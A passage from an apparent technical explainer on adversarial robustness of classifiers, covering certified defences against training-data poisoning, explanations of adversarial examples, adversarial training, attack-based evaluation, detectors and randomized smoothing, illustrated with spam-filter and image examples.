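The method requires a great deal of computation. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues tested only linear models, with between 80 and 320 training examples and at most ten features, and gave the solver one hour for each problem. On an artificial task with 100 training examples, the solver proved it had found the worst attack only when at most five labels could be flipped. There are about 75 million ways to choose five examples from 100, and about $8 \times 10^{22}$ ways to choose five from the company's 100,000 messages.

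On the same small problems, the earlier incomplete methods could not certify any test examples, partly because one altered training example has much more influence in a set of 100 than in a set of 100,000. For now, the exact method is therefore more useful to researchers than to a company with a spam filter. Researchers can use it to see what the worst attacks look like and how much protection the faster methods fail to prove.

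Both methods certify one training run, with fixed starting weights and a fixed order of examples. If the company retrains with a different random seed, it needs a new certificate.

### Changes to training data and test inputs together

A partition certificate can cover a message that arrives with a backdoor footer, since the company counts the votes on that exact message. But the company can't tell from the votes on ordinary test messages how often messages with an unknown footer would be certified. To know that in advance, it needs a certificate that also covers changes to the test message.

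In October 2026, Rose and Oprea published a method for proving that limited tampering with training data cannot change a decision. It draws random bags of training examples, adds random noise to the examples' features, and trains a classifier on each bag. If the attacker can change labels, it also flips some labels at random. It can add noise to the test input before each classifier votes, a technique researchers had already used against evasion. Most bags contain only a few poisoned examples, and the noise makes those harder to distinguish from the originals.

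One of Rose and Oprea's experiments shows the benefit of combining these steps. It uses MNIST-17, which contains only the ones and sevens from MNIST and has 13,007 training images. They draw bags of 100 images. If an attacker has altered 2% of the training images, a bag contains two altered images on average, and only 13% of bags contain none. With bagging alone, one would have to assume that the attacker controls the votes of the models trained on the other 87%.

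Now suppose the attacker can move each image by a distance of at most 1, for example by turning one black pixel white or by changing 100 pixels by a tenth of that amount. Suppose also that the method adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every pixel. If a bag contains $s$ altered images, the probability of any given vote can change by at most

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{s}}{2}\right) - 1,$$

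where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is 0 for a bag with no altered images, 38 percentage points for a bag with one and 52 points for a bag with two. Averaged over all bags, the limit is about 46 points instead of 87, so a unanimous vote would keep at least 54% and the decision would stand.

If the attacker can also move the test image by a distance of 1, the same calculation uses $\sqrt{s+1}$ and gives about 59 points, which is too much to certify even a unanimous vote. Rose and Oprea therefore get stronger certificates by comparing the noisy data with and without the attack in many ways, each of which rules out some possible results of the vote. Their method can combine different kinds of noise and different limits on the attacker without a new proof for each combination.

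For backdoor attacks on MNIST-17 with these limits on each image, certified accuracy was over 45% when the attacker had altered 2% of the training images, or about 260. RAB, an earlier defence that adds noise to the whole training set without drawing bags, gave no useful certificates when more than 0.5% of the images were altered. RAB would need roughly 11 times as much noise because it has to hide all 260 altered images at once, instead of about two in each bag.

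The advantage of adding noise depends on the attacker making only small changes. On MNIST, the certificates were much larger than with bagging alone when the distance was limited to 1, but almost the same when the limit was 2. Rose and Oprea point out that hiding large changes would take so much noise that the images would be impossible to classify, so bagging without noise is better in that case.

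Random label flips were useful only on tasks with two classes. Each image has many pixels but only one label, so an incorrect label hinders learning more than some noise in the pixels. On MNIST-17, adding strong noise to both images and labels gave some certificates against an attacker who changed both in up to 3.5% of the training set.

Each MNIST experiment required 10,000 classifiers and each CIFAR-10 experiment required 1,000, all of which must vote on every decision. Rose and Oprea say that future methods might avoid this with direct calculations like the one Rosenfeld and colleagues used for linear classifiers.

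Combining fixed parts with noise in the test input takes less computation. Rose and Oprea derive the guarantee for this approach with their own method and credit the result to Saxena and colleagues (2026). Suppose an attacker can affect 5 of 50 parts, and the noise ensures that changes to a test message move the votes of the other classifiers by at most 30 points. The total change is then at most $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.37$, or 37 points. The company would train its 50 classifiers only once, but would still have to run them on many noisy copies of each message.

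### What the company would have to give up

The table compares the number of classifiers and the amount of tampering in published tests. The tests used different data and attackers, so the figures give only a rough idea of what each method can do.

| Method | Classifiers trained | What the attacker changes | Proven tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition | 50 | Inserts or removes images | 9 changes with 50,000 training images, for half of CIFAR-10 test images |
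| Partition with trusted inputs | 1,000 | Flips labels | 392 of 50,000, for half of CIFAR-10 test images |
| Label smoothing | 1 | Flips labels | 175 of 50,000, for half of CIFAR-10 test images |
| Bags with noise | 10,000 | Slightly alters training and test images | About 260 of 13,007, for over 45% of MNIST-17 test images |
| Exact certification | 1 | Flips labels | Solved exactly for up to 5 of 100, on an artificial task |

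Partitioning is probably the most practical choice for a spam filter. It covers inserted messages, which Rose and Oprea's threat model doesn't, and fifty simple filters take little compute to train and run. But whether their certificates are large enough depends on how many poisoned messages the company expects.

If an audit has limited false labels to 300, the company needs at least 600 classifiers to certify a decision against them. Each would learn from about 167 messages, and with exactly 600, all of them would have to agree for the decision to be certified. Classifiers trained on so few messages will often disagree about unusual mail, so many decisions would have no certificate.

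The company can get much more protection from the same number of classifiers if it knows who labelled each message, because it can then assign all the messages labelled by one employee to the same part. With 200 employees and 50 parts, each part would contain the work of about four people. An attacker who hijacks one account could then flip all 500 of its labels and still affect only one vote. In the example with 36 votes against 10, the decision would not change even if an attacker hijacked 13 accounts, which together supply 6,500 labels. This method depends on reliable records of who labelled each message, and it would not stop a spammer who writes messages for many employees to label.

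## Training on manipulated inputs and testing the result by attack

Even if all 100,000 of the company's training messages were honest and correctly labelled, spammers could still change their messages after training, and clean data would not prepare the filter for that. The effect is easiest to measure with images. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary neural network on the unaltered CIFAR-10 images that classified 94.23% of the test images correctly. When they changed each colour value in the test images, which can range from 0 to 255, by at most 8, the network classified none of the images correctly.

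### How small changes add up

A linear classifier shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose it has 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. If an attacker moves one feature by 0.05, the score shifts by only 0.005. But the attacker can move every feature in the direction that raises the score, and the total shift is then

$$\varepsilon \sum_j |w_j| = 0.05 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.1 = 5.$$

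An input with a score of −4 ends up at 1 and changes class.

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect, because most of them cancel out. If a coin flip decides whether each feature moves up or down by 0.05, the score typically shifts by about 0.16. Someone who tested this classifier only with random noise would conclude that it was very stable. With four times as many features, the attacker's shift would grow to 20, while the typical random shift would grow only to 0.32.

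### Competing explanations

Researchers disagree about why trained classifiers are so easy to mislead in this way. Gorton and Lewis (2025) wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that after nearly a decade of work there was still "no widely accepted explanation".

An early proposal was that neural networks behave too much like the linear classifier above. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that designers choose nearly linear components because they are easier to train. If that is the cause, an attack designed for linear classifiers should also work on networks. They therefore changed all the features of an input $x$ at once:

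$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how fast the loss rises as each feature increases, and the attack keeps only its sign. This single-step attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Adversarial examples fill continuous stretches along this direction instead of isolated pockets. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) connects this with the fact that an example made for one model often causes errors in another.

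Linearity can't be the whole explanation. If the loss were exactly linear within the budget, the single step would do the most damage possible, but Carlini and Wagner (2016) reported in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that several smaller steps work better. Linearity also doesn't explain why training gives weight to so many weak features.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that these features do help predict the label. Let $y$ be 1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature $\phi$, which is a number computed from the input $x$, is useful if $y\,\phi(x)$ is positive on average. A useful feature is fragile if that average is no longer positive after an attacker changes each input as harmfully as the budget allows.

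A model that Tao and colleagues analysed shows why training would use fragile features. With some numbers filled in, suppose one strong feature averages 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, while 1,200 weak features average only 0.05 and −0.05. Each feature varies independently with a standard deviation of one third. The most accurate classifier on ordinary inputs gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and each weak feature a weight of 0.05. In the positive class its score averages

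$$1 + 1{,}200 \times 0.05^2 = 4,$$

which is six standard deviations above zero, so it almost never makes a mistake. An attacker who can move each feature by 0.1 turns the weak features from 0.05 to −0.05. The average score falls to −2.1, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. A classifier that used only the strong feature would have an accuracy of 99.87% without the attack and 99.65% with it. Ordinary training prefers the fragile classifier because it is slightly more accurate on ordinary inputs, and no amount of clean data would change that.

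The main evidence for this explanation comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who altered images slightly until an ordinary classifier gave them a chosen class, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog, and then relabelled them with that class. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person. A new classifier trained only on these images still did far better than chance on ordinary test images, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes. They also built a training set from robust features alone, and ordinary training on it produced fairly robust classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) acknowledges that this explanation would account for attacks transferring between models, since different models could learn the same fragile features. But it disputes how useful these features are to models trained by other methods.

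Fragile features may not account for every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit a blind spot in one model's weights without adding or removing any feature of the data.

Gorton and Lewis instead emphasise superposition, which occurs when a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, which distinguishes 1,000 ImageNet classes using a layer of 512 numbers. Directions for 1,000 classes can't all be perpendicular in 512 dimensions, so raising one feature slightly changes others. Ordinary inputs activate few features at a time, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many features whose interference adds up. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*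 (Elimadi, 2026) connects this interference with fragile features. In its experiments, adversarial training made networks drop fragile features, and the dropped features had interfered with others more than the remaining ones did.

Another explanation is that classifiers have too few examples to learn robust rules. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied two classes whose members scatter randomly around opposite centres. A single example can be enough for good accuracy on ordinary inputs, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{d}/\log d$, where $d$ is the number of features. A centre estimated from one example is slightly wrong in every feature. These errors mostly cancel out on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can exploit all of them together.

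Experiments support the view that the amount of data matters, at least when training includes attacks. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained a network on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and it classified 57% of test images correctly under attack. When 90% of the training data came from a set of 50 million artificial images, the figure rose to 74%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes much of the difficulty of robust classification to the amount of data. These results are compatible with the other explanations, because a classifier may need many examples to learn which features stay reliable under attack.

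### Training against the worst permitted change

In symbols, adversarial training minimises the average loss after the most damaging change within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\delta$ is the change to the input. The condition $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ means that no feature may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The label $y$ stays the same, so this training fits the model to any false labels, just as ordinary training does.

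A linear spam filter is a simple case because the company can find the worst change exactly. Suppose the attacker may add five words to a spam message with a score of 4, and the five most legitimate-looking words it lacks have weights of −1.3, −1.1, −0.9, −0.8 and −0.7. Adding them lowers the score to −0.8, and the message gets through. To train against this attack, the company adds the words itself, keeps the label "spam" and trains on the result. The filter gives the altered message a spam probability of only 31%, so the earlier formula for logistic regression raises the weight of each of its words by $0.69r$, where $r$ is the step size. The unaltered message would have raised them by only $0.02r$. After many such updates, adding the five words lowers a spam message's score much less.

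For a neural network nobody can usually find the worst change exactly, so developers search for a damaging one with projected gradient descent (PGD). On CIFAR-10, the usual budget allows each colour value to move by 8. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, start from a small random change and repeat the following step ten times for each image:

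$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-8,\,8]}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + 2\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),\,y)\big)\Big).$$

A colour value of 100 in the original image might be raised to 103 by the random start. If increasing it further would raise the loss, the first step makes it 105 and the second 107. The third would make it 109, which exceeds the budget, so clipping brings it back to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign, in which case the next step lowers it to 106. All 3,072 colour values in the image move at the same time. After the last step, the training program updates the network's weights using the altered image and its original label.

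The search has to start again each time the image comes up, because the weights have changed. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, an update with ten attack steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. PGD may also miss the most damaging change, so a low loss during training doesn't prove that the network can withstand every change within the budget.

### What robust learning could achieve in principle

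One theoretical result gives grounds for optimism about this approach. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) considered an attacker who may replace each input with anything from a set the learner knows in advance. They proved that if a class of rules has a finite VC dimension, some learning method can get as close as desired to the robust accuracy of the best rule in the class, given enough examples. The number of examples required can be exponential in the VC dimension, and the proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the training sample.

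However, the method may have to produce a rule from outside the class. Montasser and colleagues constructed classes with a VC dimension of only 1 in which choosing the rule with the lowest worst-case training loss can fail. Every rule in such a class gets some altered inputs wrong. The learner can avoid rules that make these errors near the training examples, but the rule it chooses may make them near inputs it hasn't seen. For any sample size, there is a class where the chosen rule has at least a one in seven chance of having a robust error above one eighth, even though another rule in the class has none. In their construction, no two rules get the same altered input wrong, so a majority vote among three of them would always be right, but the vote is not a rule in the class.

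This failure may be uncommon in practice. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that a learner can stay within the class if the collection of sets describing where each rule's decision could change within the budget also has a finite VC dimension. Its authors believe most natural classes meet this condition.

The other encouraging result concerns whether an accurate, robust classifier can exist. It couldn't if images of cats and dogs were so similar that a permitted change turned one into the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. In CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.212 on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, so any two training images from different classes differed by at least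 54 of 255 levels in at least one colour value. They found similar gaps in MNIST, in a subset of ImageNet and, after removing three faulty examples, in a collection of house numbers.

If the classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can resist every change of size up to $r$ by assigning each input to the class with the nearest possible member. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from the others. After a change of up to $r$, it is still within $r$ of its own class and at least $r$ from the others, so its own class is at least as near as any other. For CIFAR-10, $r$ could be about 27 levels, more than three times the usual limit of 8.

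But the rule requires knowing every possible image of each class, and Yang and colleagues could only measure distances between images in the data sets. A new picture of a cat may be nearer to a training picture of a dog than to any training picture of a cat, so their argument gives no reason to expect training to find a robust classifier. They found that the best existing methods did much worse on test images than on training images, and that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap.

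### The record on standard tests

The measured results are well below what would be possible according to this argument. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary classifiers with 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers trained to resist attack. The table shows results for three image collections. CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The last two columns are averages over all the robust models for each collection.

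| Images and budget | Best robust accuracy | Same model's accuracy on unaltered images | Average accuracy lost, against the same or a similar design | Average accuracy lost, against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 75.28% | 93.6% | 7.6 points | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels | 44.78% | 75.13% | 17.5 points | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4 levels | 62.12% | 78.80% | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |

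The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024. The network by Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack and 95.76% on unaltered images. Its accuracy under attack was about the same as that of earlier models, but it lost less accuracy on unaltered images.

Comparing an adversarially trained model with an ordinary model of similar design gives a better estimate of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on unmanipulated inputs than comparing it with the best ordinary model, because the best ordinary models also benefit from newer designs. For about half the models, though, Bunzel could not find a published accuracy for the same design and used a related one. The loss of accuracy has shrunk over time. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust models are on average 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model.

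Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a company can choose between the robust classifier in the table and an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that is 99.5% accurate on unattacked images but fails on every attacked one. The robust classifier makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 7% of images are attacked. If a mistake on an attacked image does a hundred times as much harm as any other mistake, the threshold falls to about 0.08%.

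Larger models and more data would help, but Bartoldson and colleagues expect the gains to stop at around 90% on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images and fitted a formula of the following kind to the loss:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

As the number of parameters $N$ and the number of images $D$ grow, the terms containing them shrink, but $E$ remains. The values of $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the artificial images are. Even with perfectly realistic images, they estimated that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time. Their best model, with a robust accuracy of 74%, took more than $10^{21}$ calculations. The estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates by a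 factor of about a billion, and a more efficient training method would change it.

They also showed people the altered images that fooled their best model. From this small study, they estimated that people too would get only about 90% of attacked images right, because the attack had changed the other 10% so much that the original label no longer fitted. A classifier could therefore reach 100% robust accuracy on this test only by giving answers that people consider wrong. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that classes are far apart, because an altered picture of a horse can stop looking like a horse to people without coming close to any real picture of a deer.

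### Changes that training did not cover

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for changes within its budget, but attackers may use others. For example, moving a picture one pixel to the left can change colour values along sharp edges by 100 levels or more, even though the shift looks harmless. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review and testing toolkit by an independent researcher, describes a 2023 benchmark that applied nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths to 16 models. When the attacker could choose the most effective kind for each model, accuracy was below random guessing, even for models that did well on average.

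Robust classifiers can also disagree with people about images that aren't slightly altered copies of other images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust ImageNet classifiers labeled differently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with people about half the time, but the design largely guarantees this, since exactly one of the two classifiers matches each person's choice. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which provide a better test, agreed with individual people on the same pictures 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

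The training data can undermine adversarial training too, even if every label is correct. In the example with one strong and 1,200 weak features, adversarial training on clean data with a budget of 0.1 pushes the weak features from 0.05 to −0.05. They no longer help, so the classifier learns to ignore them. But if an attacker has already raised them to 0.15 in the positive training examples and lowered them by the same amount in the negative ones, adversarial training pushes them down only to 0.05. They still seem reliable, so the classifier uses them. In real inputs they average 0.05, so an attack after training can reverse them as before.

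Tao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by altering every training image by up to 8 levels. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy fell from 46.99% to 35.44%. Its accuracy on unaltered test images rose from 82.17% to 88.07%, so testing only on those images would not have revealed the loss of robustness.

Training with a larger budget solves this problem. If the attacker moved each training image by at most $\varepsilon$ and can later move a test image by at most $\varepsilon$, training with a budget of $2\varepsilon$ covers both changes. In the experiment, a budget of 14 levels was enough, and robust accuracy recovered to 48.63%. The attacker also needs access to much of the data. When only 40% of the training images were poisoned, robust accuracy under a 20-step attack fell by less than two points, and with 10% poisoned it didn't fall at all.

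Adversarial training needs no adjustment to help against some other poisoning attacks. One attack that altered training images reduced an ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered test images to 8.6%. A network trained adversarially on the same poisoned data reached 77.35%.

### Testing with several attacks

Robust accuracy is always measured with a particular attack, and a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Tao and colleagues' network trained on clean images had a robust accuracy of 56.6% against the one-step attack, 50.6% against 20 steps of PGD, 50.4% against 100 steps, and 47.0% against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

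Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and try to maximise different loss functions. A third looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to a mistake. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. Because the tester doesn't have to tune any settings, results from different laboratories are easier to compare. According to Talluri, when AutoAttack's creators retested more than 50 defended models, all but one had lower robust accuracy than originally reported, often by more than ten points.

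AutoAttack still gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Talluri cites a later attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

### Signs of a false pass

A common reason for an inflated score is that a defence hides the gradient without making the classifier more robust. Researchers call this obfuscated gradients or gradient masking. Suppose the company rounds each of the 1,000 features in the linear example to the nearest 0.1 before classifying. Rounding usually removes tiny changes, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But the attacker can get the directions from the signs of the weights in the classifier without rounding. If the attacker then moves each feature by 0.05, about half of them cross into the next step and change by 0.1, so the total shift is still about 5.

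Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner studied this problem in 2018 and broke seven recently published defences that relied on it. They listed several warning signs that a tester can check:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps. With more steps the search should find changes at least as damaging, so PGD is probably getting stuck.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients does better than one with full access, even though the second attacker has more information.
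- Trying random changes within the budget finds mistakes that PGD missed.
- Raising the budget doesn't increase the attack's success. With an unlimited budget the attacker can replace the whole image, so accuracy should fall to zero.

Passing these checks doesn't prove that a classifier is robust. Talluri also notes that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training that balances ordinary against robust accuracy, can, with some settings, mask gradients. A company therefore can't assume that a result is sound just because it used a well-known training method.

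### Attacking the defence itself

A fixed set of attacks can't cover every defence, so testers also need adaptive attacks. The tester first works out which part of the defence would stop a standard attack. If the defence includes a step without a useful gradient, such as rounding inputs, the tester replaces that step with a smooth approximation when calculating the direction of the attack. If the defence changes each input randomly, the tester averages the gradient over many random draws. The tester then checks that the attack works on the complete, unmodified defence.

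Diffusion purification, a recent defence, adds noise to an image and uses an image generator to remove it, in the hope of removing the attacker's change as well. Early tests gave good results, but they used incorrectly calculated gradients through the generator and too few random draws. Talluri reports that the defence's robustness collapsed once researchers corrected both mistakes, even when the classifier took a majority vote over several purified copies.

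The developer of a defence may not find the attack that breaks it. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and three colleagues broke 13 published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. So the company should ideally ask people who didn't build the defence to attack it, and give them the code and weights.

Testing a defence by attacking it takes expert time, though software may eventually do more of the work. Talluri describes a 2025 benchmark in which the best AI agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. Newer agents may do considerably better.

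### Detecting altered inputs

Some defences try to recognise adversarial examples and refuse to classify them. In 2022, Tramèr proved that recognising adversarial examples is closely related to classifying them correctly, although it may seem easier because the detector doesn't have to know what the original image showed.

Suppose a classifier with a detector accepts an image $x$ and labels it correctly, and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within distance $\varepsilon$. Anyone could then build a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust to changes to $x$ of up to $\varepsilon/2$. Given an altered image $z$, the new classifier searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns its label. The search always succeeds because $x$ is one of those images. Any accepted image it finds is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$,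 so its label must be correct.

A detector that worked for 90% of CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 16 levels would therefore imply that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8 levels is possible. The best model on the leaderboard has 75%. Tramèr examined 13 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 11 of them would imply classifiers far more robust than any then known, so those claims were probably wrong.

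The proof doesn't rule out useful detectors. It relies on searching every nearby image, which would take far too long, so a practical detector might exist where a practical robust classifier doesn't. The proof also covers only detectors meant to stop every change within the budget. A detector that catches careless attackers can still be worth having if somebody handles the inputs it rejects.

### The phishing detector

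The commercial phishing detector mentioned earlier had people to do that. It checked images of web pages for signs that they imitated a known brand and passed uncertain cases to security analysts. The attackers had cropped images, blurred them and masked parts of them, but showed no sign of having calculated gradients.

The 100 adversarial examples that investigators found are about 2% of the uncertain cases, but they don't show how often such tricks worked. If a page had fooled the detector completely, the detector would have marked it as safe and the analysts would never have seen it.

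These changes are far outside the budgets on the leaderboard. In a logo 100 pixels wide and 100 high, masking a 20-by-20 corner alters only 4% of the pixels, but it can change some colour values by up to 255 levels, while the CIFAR-10 budget allows 8. A slight blur that averages each pixel with its two neighbours lowers a white pixel beside a black edge from 255 to 170. A classifier could therefore resist every change of up to 8 levels and still miss the blurred logo.

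The attackers could make such large changes because the victim never sees the original image and only has to believe that the page belongs to the bank. A better threat model for this detector would list the ways a logo can change and still convince a customer.

A list like this can be easier to train against than a pixel budget. If the company considers 1,000 combinations of crop, mask and blur, it can try them all on each training image and train on the most damaging one, without using gradients. Montasser and colleagues' theory suggests that a longer list need not require much more data, because the number of examples their method needs grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of permitted changes. The analysts can add new tricks as they find them, but they should also check a random sample of the pages that the detector marked as safe, because the most successful attacks would be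 there.

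## Proving that small changes to an input cannot change a decision

Even if every attack a tester tries fails, a better one may succeed. A proof rules that out, and for a linear spam filter the company can get one by adding up a few numbers. Suppose a spammer can add five words to a message, and after adversarial training the five most legitimate-looking words in the vocabulary have weights that add up to −3.1. No five words can lower a message's score by more than 3.1, so the filter will still catch any spam message that starts with a score above 3.1. This guarantee, called a certificate, holds even if the attacker knows every weight and has unlimited time.

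Neural networks are much harder to analyse. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, allowing each colour value to change by up to 2 levels. The network classified 72.41% of test images correctly under AutoAttack. They then ran a verifier, a program that searches for a proof, on ten images for up to 1,000 seconds each. The verifier could not prove that any of the decisions was safe, though some or all of them may be.

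A network's true robust accuracy within a budget is at most its accuracy under attack and at least its certified accuracy. The same team trained a second network to be easier to verify. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was lower, at 68.39%, but its certified accuracy was 65.08%. A stronger attack within the budget could therefore reduce the second network's accuracy by at most another 3.3 points, while the first network's might fall much further.

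### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a certificate without analysing the network. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out exactly how much protection this gives. They measured changes by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1.

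Suppose the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the network labels at least 90% of the noisy copies of an image "cat". An attacker who alters the image shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small, the old and new distributions of copies overlap heavily, so the share labelled "cat" can't fall by much.

To find out how far the share labelled "cat" can fall, Cohen and colleagues considered every classifier that would label 90% of the original cloud "cat", and asked which would label the fewest copies "cat" after the shift. The worst one has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, with "cat" on the near side and another class on the far side. Since 90% of the cloud is on the near side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 0.64. If the attacker moves the image 0.3 towards the boundary, 75% of the copies are still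 on the near side, and the share doesn't fall to 50% until the shift reaches 0.64.

Any other classifier, including the company's network, keeps at least as many votes for "cat". In general, if the most common answer has a probability of at least $p$ and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the answer stays the same for every change $\delta$ with

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

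where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$. The right-hand side is the certified radius. The formula assumes that all the other votes could go to a single rival. If the company knows they are divided among several classes, a longer formula gives a larger radius.

With a radius of 0.64, the decision would stay the same if an attacker changed any one colour value by 163 of its 255 levels, or all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image by about 3 levels each.

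The argument works for a network of any size or design because it uses only the votes. But the certificate covers the result of the vote, not the original network's answer, which may still be easy to change. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) lists this as a limitation for applications that need the original predictor's output. The company would have to base its decisions on the vote.

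### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it in two stages. They first classified 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer, then 100,000 new copies to measure how often that answer appears. The second set has to be new because the answer may have been the most common in the first set partly by luck. If 90,300 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "cat", $p$ is at least 90% with 99.9% confidence, which gives the radius of 0.64. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

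The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the method can certify a radius of at most about $3.8\sigma$, which is 1.9 when $\sigma = 0.5$. Certifying a radius of 3 with $\sigma = 1$ and 10,000 copies requires at least 9,997 of them to get the same label.

On a graphics card of the time, one certificate took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image, so certifying 1,000 ImageNet images would have taken about 31 hours. Predictions need fewer copies of each image than certificates do. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the method declined to answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it declined for only 1%. An attacker could make the method decline much more often by altering images so that two classes are nearly tied, so the company would need a plan for images without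 an answer.

Noise of 0.5 is half the full range of a colour value, and ordinary networks do badly on such images. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images. Later researchers used a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to remove noise, to clean each copy before classifying it. This allows them to use an existing classifier, but the cleaned images differ somewhat from real ones. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for the noise that produced the most misleading cleaned images and trained the classifier on those images. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 68% with random noise to 74%.

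Adding too little noise makes it impossible to certify large changes, but adding too much hides the details that distinguish the classes. The best amount varies from image to image, but the company can't simply choose it for each one, because an attacker might alter an image so that the program chooses a different amount. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* by Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) uses one smoothed classifier to choose the noise and a second to classify the image. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their chances of error add up. The method takes about 60% more computation. At a radius of 0.75 on CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was a fifth higher than that of earlier methods that varied the noise.

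### Following intervals through a network

Other methods examine the network itself. The simplest is interval bound propagation, which calculates a range for every number in the network, layer by layer, starting from the range of each input. Many networks consist mainly of units that add up weighted inputs and replace a negative result with zero. If such a unit computes $2a - b$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its lowest output is $2 \times 0.4 - 0.3 = 0.5$ and its highest is $2 \times 0.6 - 0.1 = 1.1$. Each layer's output ranges become the next layer's input ranges. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the decision has a certificate.

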